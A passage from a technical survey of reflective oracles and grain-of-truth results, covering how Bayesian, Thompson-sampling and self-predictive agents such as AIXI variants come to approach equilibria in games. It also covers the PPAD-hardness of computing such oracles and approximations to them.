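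The second reply explains how ties can occur when machines can compute the payoffs, but not when the payoffs are random. Suppose Even is impatient and gets 1 for matching on heads and w for matching on tails. Even is indifferent only if the forecast probability that Odd will play heads is exactly w/(1 + w), which is 1/3 when w is 1/2. Once the oracle is fixed, ζ makes one forecast after each of countably many histories, so ties are possible for only countably many values of w. Foster and Young's theorem applies to every learning rule, including this one.

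We could choose the oracle after the payoffs, so that it contains them. For any list of real numbers, some reflective oracle stores that list in its cutoffs for a machine that always loops. Players with the chosen oracle could compute best responses and would approach an equilibrium. But the oracle could then use both players' private payoffs in its forecasts, which Foster and Young's assumptions forbid.

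If the players are perfectly rational, the convergence result therefore depends on the exact payoffs. They approach an equilibrium when a win is worth exactly 1 and a loss 0, but for a fixed oracle they fail to do so in almost every game with slightly different payoffs.

The objection is much weaker against players who accept a tiny loss. Suppose each player rounds their own payoffs to nine decimal places and then plays optimally for the rounded payoffs. The rounded payoffs are computable, so the players' strategies are in the reflective class and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to the rounded game. An approximate equilibrium of the rounded game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, with an error larger by about a billionth. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply, because these players are not exactly optimal for their true payoffs.

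### Players who do not know the game

So far the players have known the rules and their own payoffs. Leike and colleagues also consider players who know neither and may not even know that other players exist. Each player sees only their own actions, observations and rewards, and has beliefs over the reflective class of environments. The other players are part of each player's environment.

Bayes-optimal players can fail to reach an equilibrium here even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues show this with a version of matching pennies in which Even repeats a three-step pattern and Odd always plays heads:

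| Step | Even plays | Odd plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Even |
| 2 | Heads | Heads | Even |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Odd |

Even's average reward is 2/3 and Odd's is 1/3, and neither is playing a best response. Even could win every round by always playing heads, and Odd could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to environments where departing from its current behaviour brings a reward of 0 forever.

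For example, suppose that for every environment Odd considers, there is a second version that behaves identically until Odd first plays tails and then gives Odd zero reward for the rest of the game. Odd thinks the second version is nine times as likely. As long as Odd plays heads, both versions make the same predictions, so no observation can change this ratio. Playing tails is therefore worth at most 0.1 to Odd. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing heads is worth at least 0.33 once Odd has learned the pattern, so Odd never tries tails and never finds out that it is safe. A similar prior keeps Even in the three-step pattern, which is worth at least 0.66. In the early rounds, before the players know what rewards their behaviour will bring, the feared punishment may have to be more likely than 90% to stop them from deviating.

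Both players learn to predict what they see almost perfectly. They are mistaken about actions they never take, and a grain of truth in their priors doesn't correct this. If Odd knew the rules of matching pennies, it couldn't have this prior, because flipping a coin earns 1/2 on average whatever Even does. Leike and colleagues conclude that any meaningful convergence result for Bayesian players in unknown games requires further assumptions about the prior.

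### Thompson sampling

A player can escape a dogmatic prior by sometimes acting on a hypothesis that seems unlikely. Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, does this in proportion to the player's beliefs:

1. Draw one environment at random, giving each environment its current probability.
2. Follow an optimal strategy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the probabilities using everything seen so far, then draw again.

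The effective horizon is the number of rounds after which the remaining rounds carry at most a chosen fraction of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 7 rounds if the fraction is one half and 22 rounds if it is one tenth. The player sticks to one plan for this long because the plan's rewards may come late. The fraction shrinks towards zero during the game, so later plans get longer trials.

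If Odd used Thompson sampling with the prior above, each draw would have a 10% chance of selecting an environment without the punishment, so the chance of never selecting one in 50 draws would be about 0.5%. Once Odd knew Even's pattern, the optimal strategy for such an environment would include playing tails. The first time Odd played tails and won, the reward would rule out every environment that had predicted only zeros from then on.

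Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean* for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. This means that, as the game goes on, the average gap between the expected future reward of the player's strategy and the highest expected future reward available in the true environment tends to zero.

To apply this result to several players, Wyeth and colleagues have to show that each player's environment is in the reflective class, even when the other players also use Thompson sampling. A machine with the oracle must therefore compute the Thompson sampling strategy. This is hard because the player is following the optimal strategy for an environment drawn several rounds earlier, but the machine has to give action probabilities from the history alone. The machine first computes when the last draw took place and what the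 player believed then. It then gives more weight to environments whose optimal strategies fit the player's actions since the draw, and averages those strategies to get the next action's probabilities.

The convergence theorem now follows. A strategy is an ε-best response at some point in the game if no other strategy would earn more than ε extra from there on, given what the other players actually do. If a player's average gap is 0.0001, the probability that the gap is 0.01 or more is at most 1%. As the average gap tends to zero, the probability that the player is making an ε-best response tends to 1 for every ε > 0. This holds for all the players together, so the probability that they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium also tends to 1.

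If the oracle is limit computable, so are the strategies. One fixed set of strategies works for every computable game with a given number of players and given sets of actions and observations, whether or not the game repeats.

Thompson samplers also don't need exact ties between actions, because they randomise whenever they draw an environment.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The true environment may start with a very small prior probability, and the strategies are only limit computable. The guarantee is also weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's, which holds in every round from some point on. Here, each player can keep making bad choices forever, as long as these become rare.

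Asymptotic optimality ignores losses that a player can no longer undo. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against the strategy g∞, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If the sampler defects once to test a hypothesis, its best response from then on is to defect forever. By doing so it counts as asymptotically optimal, even though it has permanently lost the higher payoff from mutual cooperation. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the average loss per round, compared with an optimal player, tends to zero, but only by assuming that the player can recover from mistakes.

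Players also learn little about situations they don't encounter, so they may respond badly if one arises. The equilibrium they approach is therefore generally not subgame perfect and may rely on empty threats. Leike and colleagues call this unavoidable in unknown games, because players can't learn about parts of the game they never reach.

The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. In a repeated stag hunt, both hunters may end up chasing hares, since neither gains by hunting the stag alone. The outcome can depend on their priors, their early draws and the oracle.

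The last gap is in the prior. Thompson sampling has to draw an environment, so the prior weights must add up to 1. The weights used in Solomonoff induction add up to less. If they added up to 0.75, for example, the first draw would fail a quarter of the time and the player would have no plan to follow. Leike and colleagues allow such priors and call the shortfall "unimportant", which is true for Bayes-optimal players because the oracle can complete the mixture. But Thompson sampling needs each environment's individual weight. Wyeth and colleagues note that if the oracle completed each weight separately, the results might not add up to 1. Dividing every weight by the total doesn't work either, because a program can approximate the total only from below and so can't compute how much to scale the weights up.

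This version of the theorem therefore requires weights that add up to 1 and that a program can estimate to any precision. Such weights are easy to find, since we can list the machines and assign them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We don't yet know whether Thompson sampling can work with Solomonoff's weights.

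## Agents and predictors that model themselves

An agent that is part of the world it is learning about may need to predict itself as well as other agents. Solomonoff induction and AIXI, the standard models of ideal prediction and ideal action, can't do this in general because their hypotheses don't include reasoners as powerful as themselves.

### Ideal reasoners missing from their own hypotheses

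Solomonoff induction mixes the predictions of all programs that could be producing a sequence. A hypothesis whose shortest description is n bits long gets a starting weight of 1/2ⁿ, so the mixture gives every string at least 1/2ⁿ of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. We can measure a predictor's loss by adding up log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to each bit that occurred. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most n bits. For example, a predictor that knew a 100-bit law of nature from the start would have at most 100 bits less loss than the mixture, which has to learn the law.

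AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies the same idea to choosing actions. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. After each round, AIXI updates their weights and chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming it will also act optimally in every later round. A program can approximate AIXI's mixture of environments from below, but not its choices, so if two AIXI agents play matching pennies, each faces an environment that is missing from its hypotheses. Neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

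Solomonoff induction has the same problem. Its predictions of the next bit are generally only limit computable, so a process that uses them may not be among its hypotheses. As Kusum points out, giving the predictor and its hypotheses a stronger deterministic oracle only recreates the problem at a higher level.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor closed the gap in 2015 by giving the predictor and all its hypotheses the same reflective oracle, so that the dominant mixture belongs to the class it predicts. Kusum proves that the reflective class also contains any distribution whose next-bit probabilities a program can calculate from the mixture's predictions.

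The same change gives a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments that contain other agents like itself.

### Rules that cover only part of a sequence

Suppose every even bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, and no program can generate the odd bits. No hypothesis describes the whole sequence, so the usual guarantee does not apply. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this simple copying rule. They used the predictor's own probabilities to choose the odd bits so that, infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

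The unscaled predictor must assign the remaining probability to the possibility that no further bit will appear, not to the wrong bit. We know this because the predictor provably learns every computable rule of this kind if we rescale its two next-bit probabilities to add up to 1.

The reflective predictor's probabilities already add up to 1, and Kusum proves that it learns all such rules. The proof compares the reflective predictor with a rival predictor that copies its predictions on the odd bits and follows the rule on the even bits. A program can calculate the rival's predictions from the reflective predictor's, so the rival is in the reflective class no matter how the odd bits are generated.

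The reflective predictor and its rival make identical predictions on the odd bits, so they can differ only on the even bits. The rival gives each correct even bit a probability of 1. Suppose the rival's description takes 100 bits, including a constant for the encoding. Then the product of the probabilities that the reflective predictor gives to the correct even bits can never fall below 1/2¹⁰⁰. Multiplying 658 probabilities of 0.9 or less would give a product below this bound, so the reflective predictor can give at most 657 of them in the whole infinite sequence.

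Kusum's main theorem also covers rules that only limit a probability. After each history, the rule specifies a range for the chance that the next bit is 1. A range from 0 to 1 leaves the bit unrestricted, and a range containing one number fixes the chance exactly. If a prediction lies outside the range, its error is the distance to the nearest permitted value. For any process that obeys the rule, even one that no program could reproduce, the expected number of errors larger than ε is at most

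(K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the encoding. If K + C is 100, we should expect at most about 3,470 errors larger than 0.1. For errors larger than 0.01, the bound is 100 times as high. We can't tell from the theorem when the errors will occur, and Kusum doesn't calculate C.

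The proof again uses a rival, which moves each prediction to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the permitted range is 0.5 to 0.8 and the predictor gives 0.3. The rival gives 0.5, so the predictor's error is 0.2. If the true chance is in the range, the rival's expected loss on this bit, in natural logarithms, is lower by at least 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. The rival's total advantage can't exceed 100 ln 2, or about 69.3, so the squared errors have an expected sum of at most about 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470.

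Such rules arise when a program has to label pictures that someone else selects. A simple rule may determine each picture's label even if the person selecting the pictures is trying to confuse the program. The reflective predictor learns the labels without having to learn how that person chooses. The theorem also extends to events that depend on the next m bits, with a bound slightly more than m times as large.

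Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the rescaled ordinary predictor also learns rules that specify a probability instead of a bit. Kusum's theorem settles the question for the reflective predictor, but it remains open for the rescaled ordinary one.

### Calibration on every sequence

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. In 1982, Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster is almost certain to be calibrated if the data come from the forecaster's own probability distribution. Kusum shows that the reflective predictor has a version of this property on every sequence, including sequences designed to defeat it.

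Suppose the predictor repeatedly gives 1 a probability of 0.7, but 1 occurs 80% of the time. A rival that gives 0.805 on these occasions has a loss about 0.0257 nats lower per bit. If the rival's description takes 100 bits, including the constant, its total advantage can't exceed 69.3 nats, so the mismatch can last for only about 2,700 bits.

Kusum's result uses weights that vary smoothly with the forecast. To check forecasts near 0.7, for example, we could give full weight to those between 0.65 and 0.75 and let the weight fall gradually to zero at 0.6 and 0.8. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted average forecast and the weighted frequency of 1s shrinks to zero.

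A sharp cutoff would make calibration impossible against some opponents. Suppose an opponent chooses 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 1/2 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so the forecasts are badly calibrated.

With smooth weights, the theorem instead forces the forecasts towards 1/2. Only finitely many can be below 0.49, because a 1 follows each of them, and only finitely many can be above 0.51, because a 0 follows each of those. Smooth weights can't fully separate forecasts just below 1/2 from those just above it, and the 1s and 0s that follow them balance out. The liar machine L similarly forces a reflective oracle to answer with a fair coin flip.

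### One predictor that encodes the whole class

Any distribution that a program can calculate from the reflective predictor's forecasts is in the reflective class. Kusum also asks whether, conversely, a program can calculate every distribution in the class from one predictor's forecasts.

Dominance alone does not ensure that a program can calculate a distribution from a predictor's forecasts. For any predictor that gives every string positive probability, Kusum constructs a distribution whose probabilities always stay within a factor of 2 of the predictor's, but which no program can calculate from the predictor's forecasts. The construction encodes an uncomputable sequence of bits in the small differences between the two sets of probabilities.

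A similar trick produces a dominant predictor from which programs can calculate the whole class. Kusum assigns one of the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on to each pair consisting of a machine and a history. If p is the machine's completed probability of outputting 1 after the history in the pair, the new predictor gives 1 a probability of 1/3 + p/3 after the assigned history. It agrees with the old predictor after every other history. A program can recover p by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1, so a forecast of 0.6 means that p is 0.8.

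Each of these special histories is a run of 1s followed by a 0, so no sequence can pass through more than one. The change affects at most one forecast along any sequence, and every string keeps at least a third of its old probability, so the new predictor is still dominant. But to recover a hypothesis, a program may need forecasts after histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor also encodes the whole class.

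### Predicting one's actions instead of planning them

AIXI finds its best action by considering everything it might do later. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its later actions instead. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes it, Self-AIXI has a mixture of possible environments and a self-model, which is a mixture of strategies it might be following. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts.

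Each choice improves on the predicted behaviour by only one step. But the agent observes its own actions, so its self-model can learn to predict these improvements. The next choice then improves on behaviour that already includes one step of lookahead, which amounts to two steps, and the process continues. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

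One assumption was that the self-model learns to predict the agent correctly. To ensure this, the agent's real strategy should be among those the self-model considers, which is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent itself. Catt and colleagues did not prove that their self-model met this condition.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. The agent's strategy is in the reflective class, so the agent can use the dominant mixture of that class as its self-model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently reaches a similar result.

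Another assumption concerns the agent's shortfall, the difference between the best expected reward available and what it would get by behaving as its self-model predicts. On average, the shortfall after the action that makes it largest must not be much larger than the shortfall after the actions the agent actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must be less than about 11% larger.

To see how this can fail, suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 in every round for staying where it is. It could instead spend one unrewarded round entering a room with two buttons. The green button gives a reward of 1 in that round and every later one, and the red button gives nothing. The self-model assigns a 90% probability to the agent pressing red.

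On a scale where a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1, staying outside is worth 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, Self-AIXI values entering at 0.09, so it stays outside. AIXI would plan to press green, so it would value entering at 0.9 and go in. Self-AIXI would also press green once inside, but it never enters, so it never corrects its self-model.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption about the shortfall holds for all reasonable classes, apart from some exotic exceptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this for Solomonoff's weights. For any fixed number of planning steps, it constructs a computable environment and a way of measuring description length for which the agent never approaches optimal behaviour, despite having a grain of truth about itself. The agent can avoid this failure by increasing the number of planning steps without limit, but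 this brings back much of the planning that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

### Agents that belong to their own hypotheses

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single mixture of *universes*, which are programs that produce both the agent's actions and its observations. An action can then be evidence about the rest of the universe, which might include another agent with the same code.

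Ordinary Solomonoff induction works poorly for such an agent, because the agent's own actions can be as unpredictable to it as the odd bits in the copying example. Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that an agent of this kind can fail to learn from some sequences of actions and observations. With a reflective oracle, the agents' hypotheses include a universe that contains them, as long as the rest of that universe can also be computed with the oracle. Each agent therefore learns to predict its own behaviour and what it observes of the others.

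Unlike causal agents, these agents treat their own choices as evidence, so they may cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if they are unsure whether they face a copy.

Suppose two identical agents play this game repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each starts with a 20% belief that the other is an exact copy and an 80% belief that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but a copy would also cooperate, which would raise the payoff by 2. The agent therefore cooperates when it assigns more than 50% probability to the other being a copy.

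At first both defect. Each round in which their actions match strengthens the belief in a copy, by an amount that depends on how likely an independent strategy was to defect every time. With some illustrative numbers for that probability, the beliefs develop like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that an independent strategy would defect in all of them | Belief in a copy | Next action |
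|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 45% | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 56% | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. If the chance in the second column never fell below 0.25, each agent's belief that it faces a copy would never pass 50%, and both would always defect.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that play in a repeated game approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and don't rule out any history. In this equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of the game. If all the agents also start with the same mixture, play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they agree on what an unexpected action would reveal about the others.

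Every Nash equilibrium can be an embedded equilibrium, and so can mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agents' strategies are independent under their priors, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result.

Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on their priors. The paper appeals to simplicity to justify a prior that favours similar agents. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program take little more than 1,000. The paper proves that an agent and its environment are never fully independent under Solomonoff's weights, and that the dependence can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. This doesn't show that the dependence is strong enough to produce cooperation in any particular game.

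The guarantee is much weaker when the agents don't know the game, because they may have dogmatic priors. The paper proves that any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs.

Agents can also cooperate in these games without evidential reasoning. A causal agent may consider an environment that copies its action. Two such agents can learn to cooperate, each mistakenly believing that its choice *causes* the other's.

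### An oracle for the mixture itself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also offers an alternative to the reflective oracle. Its *reflective universal inductor* is a mixture of machines that can query an oracle about whether the mixture itself gives a particular next bit a probability above p. A reflective oracle would fill in missing probabilities, but this mixture leaves them out, as Solomonoff induction does.

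In return, every machine must set a limit on its oracle calls for each output bit before making any of them. The limit prevents a jump in the output probability of machines such as J, which repeats a query until the answer is 1. A reflective oracle can hide this jump by filling in the missing probability, but the new oracle can't. The limit also prevents exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents approximate it by planning over more and more steps. All the agents must also use the same prior, whereas a reflective oracle allows them to have different ones.

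The paper compares its idealised agents with foundation models, which are AI models trained to predict sequences of text and other data. Such a model can predict both its own actions and the observations that follow without simulating an endless chain of mutual predictions. The paper suggests that explicit reasoning could improve an imperfect model's predictions by adding computation, even though it adds no new information. It also suggests that AI agents built on the same base model might coordinate with little communication, because each could use its own behaviour to predict the others'. These are analogies, because the theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and training a model guarantees neither.

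## Whether practical approximations exist

Leike and colleagues describe their results as "purely theoretical" but say that a program can approximate them arbitrarily closely. This could mean any of three things:

- The program's guesses eventually get close to the oracle's answers.
- The program can get within a chosen distance of the answers in a time we can calculate in advance.
- Several agents that each run such a program get answers that fit together, so that they can play an equilibrium.

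The published theorems about reflective oracles show only that the approximations eventually converge. Leike and colleagues compare their search to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any time for a preliminary answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

Because of the machine C, no approximation can have a known accuracy on the full set of queries. A usable approximation must therefore answer fewer questions or allow some wrong answers. Even if Ann and Bob each have a fully correct oracle, they can mismatch every time if their oracles differ.

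### Stopping the search early

The backtracking search always has a current partial oracle, so we could stop it at level 10 and use that one. Level 10 has 1025¹⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, candidates, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. We need only one that passes, but the test at level 10 runs each machine for just 10 steps, so it doesn't constrain the answers about machines that take longer. Those include almost every machine of interest.

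Going deeper makes the test stricter, but correcting a mistake can then take a great deal of computation. If the search starts with a wrong answer about a machine that needs six steps to produce its output, the test can't detect the mistake before level 6. By level 5, a single first-level candidate can have up to about 1.5 billion chains of extensions, and the search may have to try all of them before it changes its first answer.

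A better search might avoid some of this work, but no program can calculate how long to wait for each answer to come within 1/3 of its final value. If one could, we could estimate the oracle's answers to within 1/3, which C makes impossible.

Two agents can agree by running the same search to the same level. If one searches a level further, it may backtrack and settle on a different equilibrium.

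### Solving a finite set of queries

An algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle's answers to a finite set of queries to a known accuracy if the queried machines ask only about each other and make a limited number of oracle calls. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a finite game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. The difficulty is the time needed to find an equilibrium.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this problem is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical one involves a network too large to list, where each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program finds a point's neighbours. We start at a point with an arrow out but none in, and must find another end of a path. The path from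 our starting point must have one, because it can't loop back or go on forever, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, but nobody has found one. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where doubling the size of the problem multiplies the running time by at most a fixed factor. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why the better-known label "NP-complete" doesn't apply. That label is for yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

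Some equilibria involve irrational probabilities, like the 1/√2 that machine D requires, so Daskalakis and colleagues allowed exponentially small errors. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two.

These results also apply to the oracle. A program that could quickly answer the queries of agents in a game would quickly find an equilibrium of that game. The problem is hard even when the machines are very simple, as we can see from the threshold games that Papadimitriou and Peng introduced in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021). Each player has a number from 0 to 1, which must be 1 if the sum of certain other players' numbers is below a threshold and 0 if the sum is above it. If the sum equals the threshold, the number can be anything from 0 to 1, just as a reflective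 oracle can randomize its answer in any way when the probability it is asked about equals the query's threshold.

We can turn a threshold game into queries by making each player's number the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that player's query. Suppose a player looks at two others and the threshold is 1/2. The player's machine picks one of those two players' queries at random, submits it and outputs the opposite of the answer. If their numbers sum to s, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − s/2. This is above 3/4 exactly when s is below 1/2, so the player's query uses the threshold 3/4.

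This player's number is 1 if both of the other numbers are 0, and 0 if either is 1. The player therefore works like a NOR gate, and any circuit can be built from NOR gates. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the proof for two-player games uses the same idea of making every equilibrium simulate a circuit gate by gate. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) proves that even finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a threshold game is PPAD-complete for any ε below 1/6.

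### How much error makes the problem easy

An ε-Nash equilibrium can be easier to find than an exact one. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, summarise what researchers know. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the main results are:

| Game | Smallest error a fast algorithm is known to guarantee | Errors that are hard to achieve |
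|---|---|---|
| Two players, many actions | About 0.31 | Some small constant |
| Three players, many actions | About 0.5 | Some small constant |
| Many players with two actions each, each affected by only some of the others | 0.5 | Every constant below 0.5 |

The last row is the most relevant to agents that make one query each. If the oracle answers every query with a fair coin flip, each agent takes its better action half the time and so loses at most 1/2. Guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this bound of 1/2 in every such game is PPAD-hard.

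For two players and a fixed error ε, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm tries all short lists of actions, which works because some approximate equilibrium uses only short lists. With n actions per player, the lists have about (ln n)/ε² entries, ignoring a constant factor. With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, that is about 690 entries, and each player has about 10²⁰⁷⁰ possible lists.

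Deng and colleagues prove that allowing larger errors doesn't help in general. For any fixed error below 1, there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm works, even if a fixed share of the players may miss the target. The proof assumes that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported algorithms that would refute a similar assumption about 3-SAT. These algorithms save too little time to contradict the assumption about PPAD.

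Many small cases are easy:

- If a machine queries only itself, its chance of outputting 1 is a formula in one unknown, and we can find a consistent answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
- If no chain of queries leads back to where it started, we can answer them one at a time, beginning with machines that make no calls.
- If two players have exactly opposite interests, as in matching pennies, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.
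- If two players have few actions, we can check every combination of actions that they might mix. There are 9 combinations with two actions each and 49 with three, but about 1.1 trillion with 20.

The hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular large game may be easy to solve. But players who solve a game separately can find different equilibria unless they use the same algorithm and the same description of the game.

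### An oracle with a soft threshold

We can also make the oracle less exact. As an illustration, suppose its probability of answering 1 rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a band of width δ centred on the threshold. If M outputs 1 with probability P, the oracle answers 1 to (M, p) with probability

1/2 + (P − p)/δ,

or with probability 0 or 1 if this is outside the range from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the oracle always answers 0 if P is below 0.45 and always answers 1 if P is above 0.55.

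Small errors in P now have small effects. An error of 0.001 changes the answer probability by at most 0.01 when δ is 0.1. With an exact oracle, even the smallest error near the threshold can change the answer from 0 to 1.

An agent that uses this oracle takes the worse of two actions only when their utilities differ by less than δ. The comparison machine E outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, so when the utilities differ by d, this probability is d/2 away from the threshold. The band extends δ/2 on each side of the threshold, so the agent always takes the better action if d is at least δ. If d is smaller, the agent takes the worse action with probability 1/2 − d/(2δ). The expected loss is d times this probability, and it reaches its maximum of δ/8 at d = δ/2. Agents with this oracle therefore play a δ/8-Nash equilibrium.

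The softened answers are slightly biased. For the liar K, whose threshold is 0.3, an exact oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7. The softened oracle with δ = 0.1 does so with probability about 0.68.

We still have to find the answers. The obvious method is to guess an answer probability x, work out how the machine would behave, and replace x with the answer that this behaviour calls for. For the liar machine L, each step replaces x with 1/2 + (1/2 − x)/δ, so it reverses the distance from 1/2 and divides it by δ. If δ is below 1, the guesses move away from 1/2 and end up jumping between 0 and 1. We can avoid this by moving only part of the way to the new value each time. With δ = 0.5 and a first guess of 0.6, the two methods give:

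| Step | Full replacement | Moving a quarter of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.500 |

A sharper oracle needs smaller steps. For L, the fraction we move must be below 2δ/(1 + δ), which is about 0.02 when δ is 0.01. For machines A and B, where A outputs the oracle's answer about B and B outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about A, the fraction must be below 2δ²/(1 + δ²), which is about 0.0002 for the same δ.

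Averaging doesn't always work. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley described a game with two players and three actions each in which the players cycle forever if they always reply to the average of past play. Softening can't make the problem easy in general, because even with δ = 1, the agents would play a 1/8-Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find in games with many two-action players. Softening also doesn't help with the full set of queries. C always gives the same output, so its chance of outputting 1 is never inside the band, and the argument against computing the oracle's answers still holds.

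The truth-teller T shows that agents can also disagree. With δ = 0.5, an agent that starts from a guess of 0.51 ends up at 1, and one that starts from 0.49 ends up at 0. Both answers are correct, but the agents will make different predictions about T.

### Limits on running time

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* keeps the answers exact but restricts the machines. The post limits both the running time allowed for each query and the length of every query in a chain of calls. Only finitely many queries are then possible, so a program can compute the answers. A time limit alone would not be enough. Suppose each query came with a number n, and the oracle had to answer correctly if the machine finished within, for example, n² steps. A machine could write down a number like 2ⁿ in about n steps and use it in its next query. Each call could then allow exponentially more time than the one before,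 so a chain of calls could simulate any program that halts.

Computing them can still take a very long time. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of at most 100 bits, and even one query can be hard. Suppose any solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long and easy to check. A machine can guess 100 random bits and output 1 if they solve the puzzle. Its chance of outputting 1 is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ if there is a solution and 0 if there isn't, so a query with threshold 1/2¹⁰¹ determines whether a solution exists. Any program that answers such queries can therefore determine whether a given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for all such puzzles.

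The post presents these results from about two hours of work and includes no code or measurements. A commenter expected the proof of these oracles' existence to work but said it was not yet rigorous.

Vanessa Kosoy limited the computing resources of the predictors as well as the machines. In *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* (December 2015), each agent uses an *optimal predictor* to estimate the utility of each action. Roughly speaking, no other predictor with similar resources does noticeably better. The predictors also have to predict each other, and Kosoy proves that the agents approach a bounded version of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by switching to another strategy that takes as little computation.

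Kosoy also considers agents that maximise a combination of expected utility and randomness. These agents choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best, much like agents with the softened oracle near a tie.

It is not clear how to build such a system. In *Reflection with optimal predictors*, Kosoy defines predictors that run in polynomial time but also receive a string of advice drawn at random. The definition allows advice that no program can produce. Under certain conditions, fixed advice is enough for the agents that randomise near ties, but someone still has to find it.

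The theorems are consistent with the hardness of finding equilibria, because they keep the number of strategies fixed as the agents' computing time grows. A commenter expected agents to approach an equilibrium only once their resources were exponential in the size of the game. Kosoy replied that the quasi-polynomial algorithm for approximate equilibria takes less than exponential time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) says that predictors of this kind could model bounded agents the way reflective oracles model unbounded ones, but it doesn't include the results.

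### Doing without a reflective oracle

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 work on program equilibrium, the study of games between programs that can read each other's code, describes programs that avoid endless simulation by stopping at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of these programs cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of this program meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end, and at 5% it contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that always defects gets 0.1 on average, compared with 1 from mutual cooperation.

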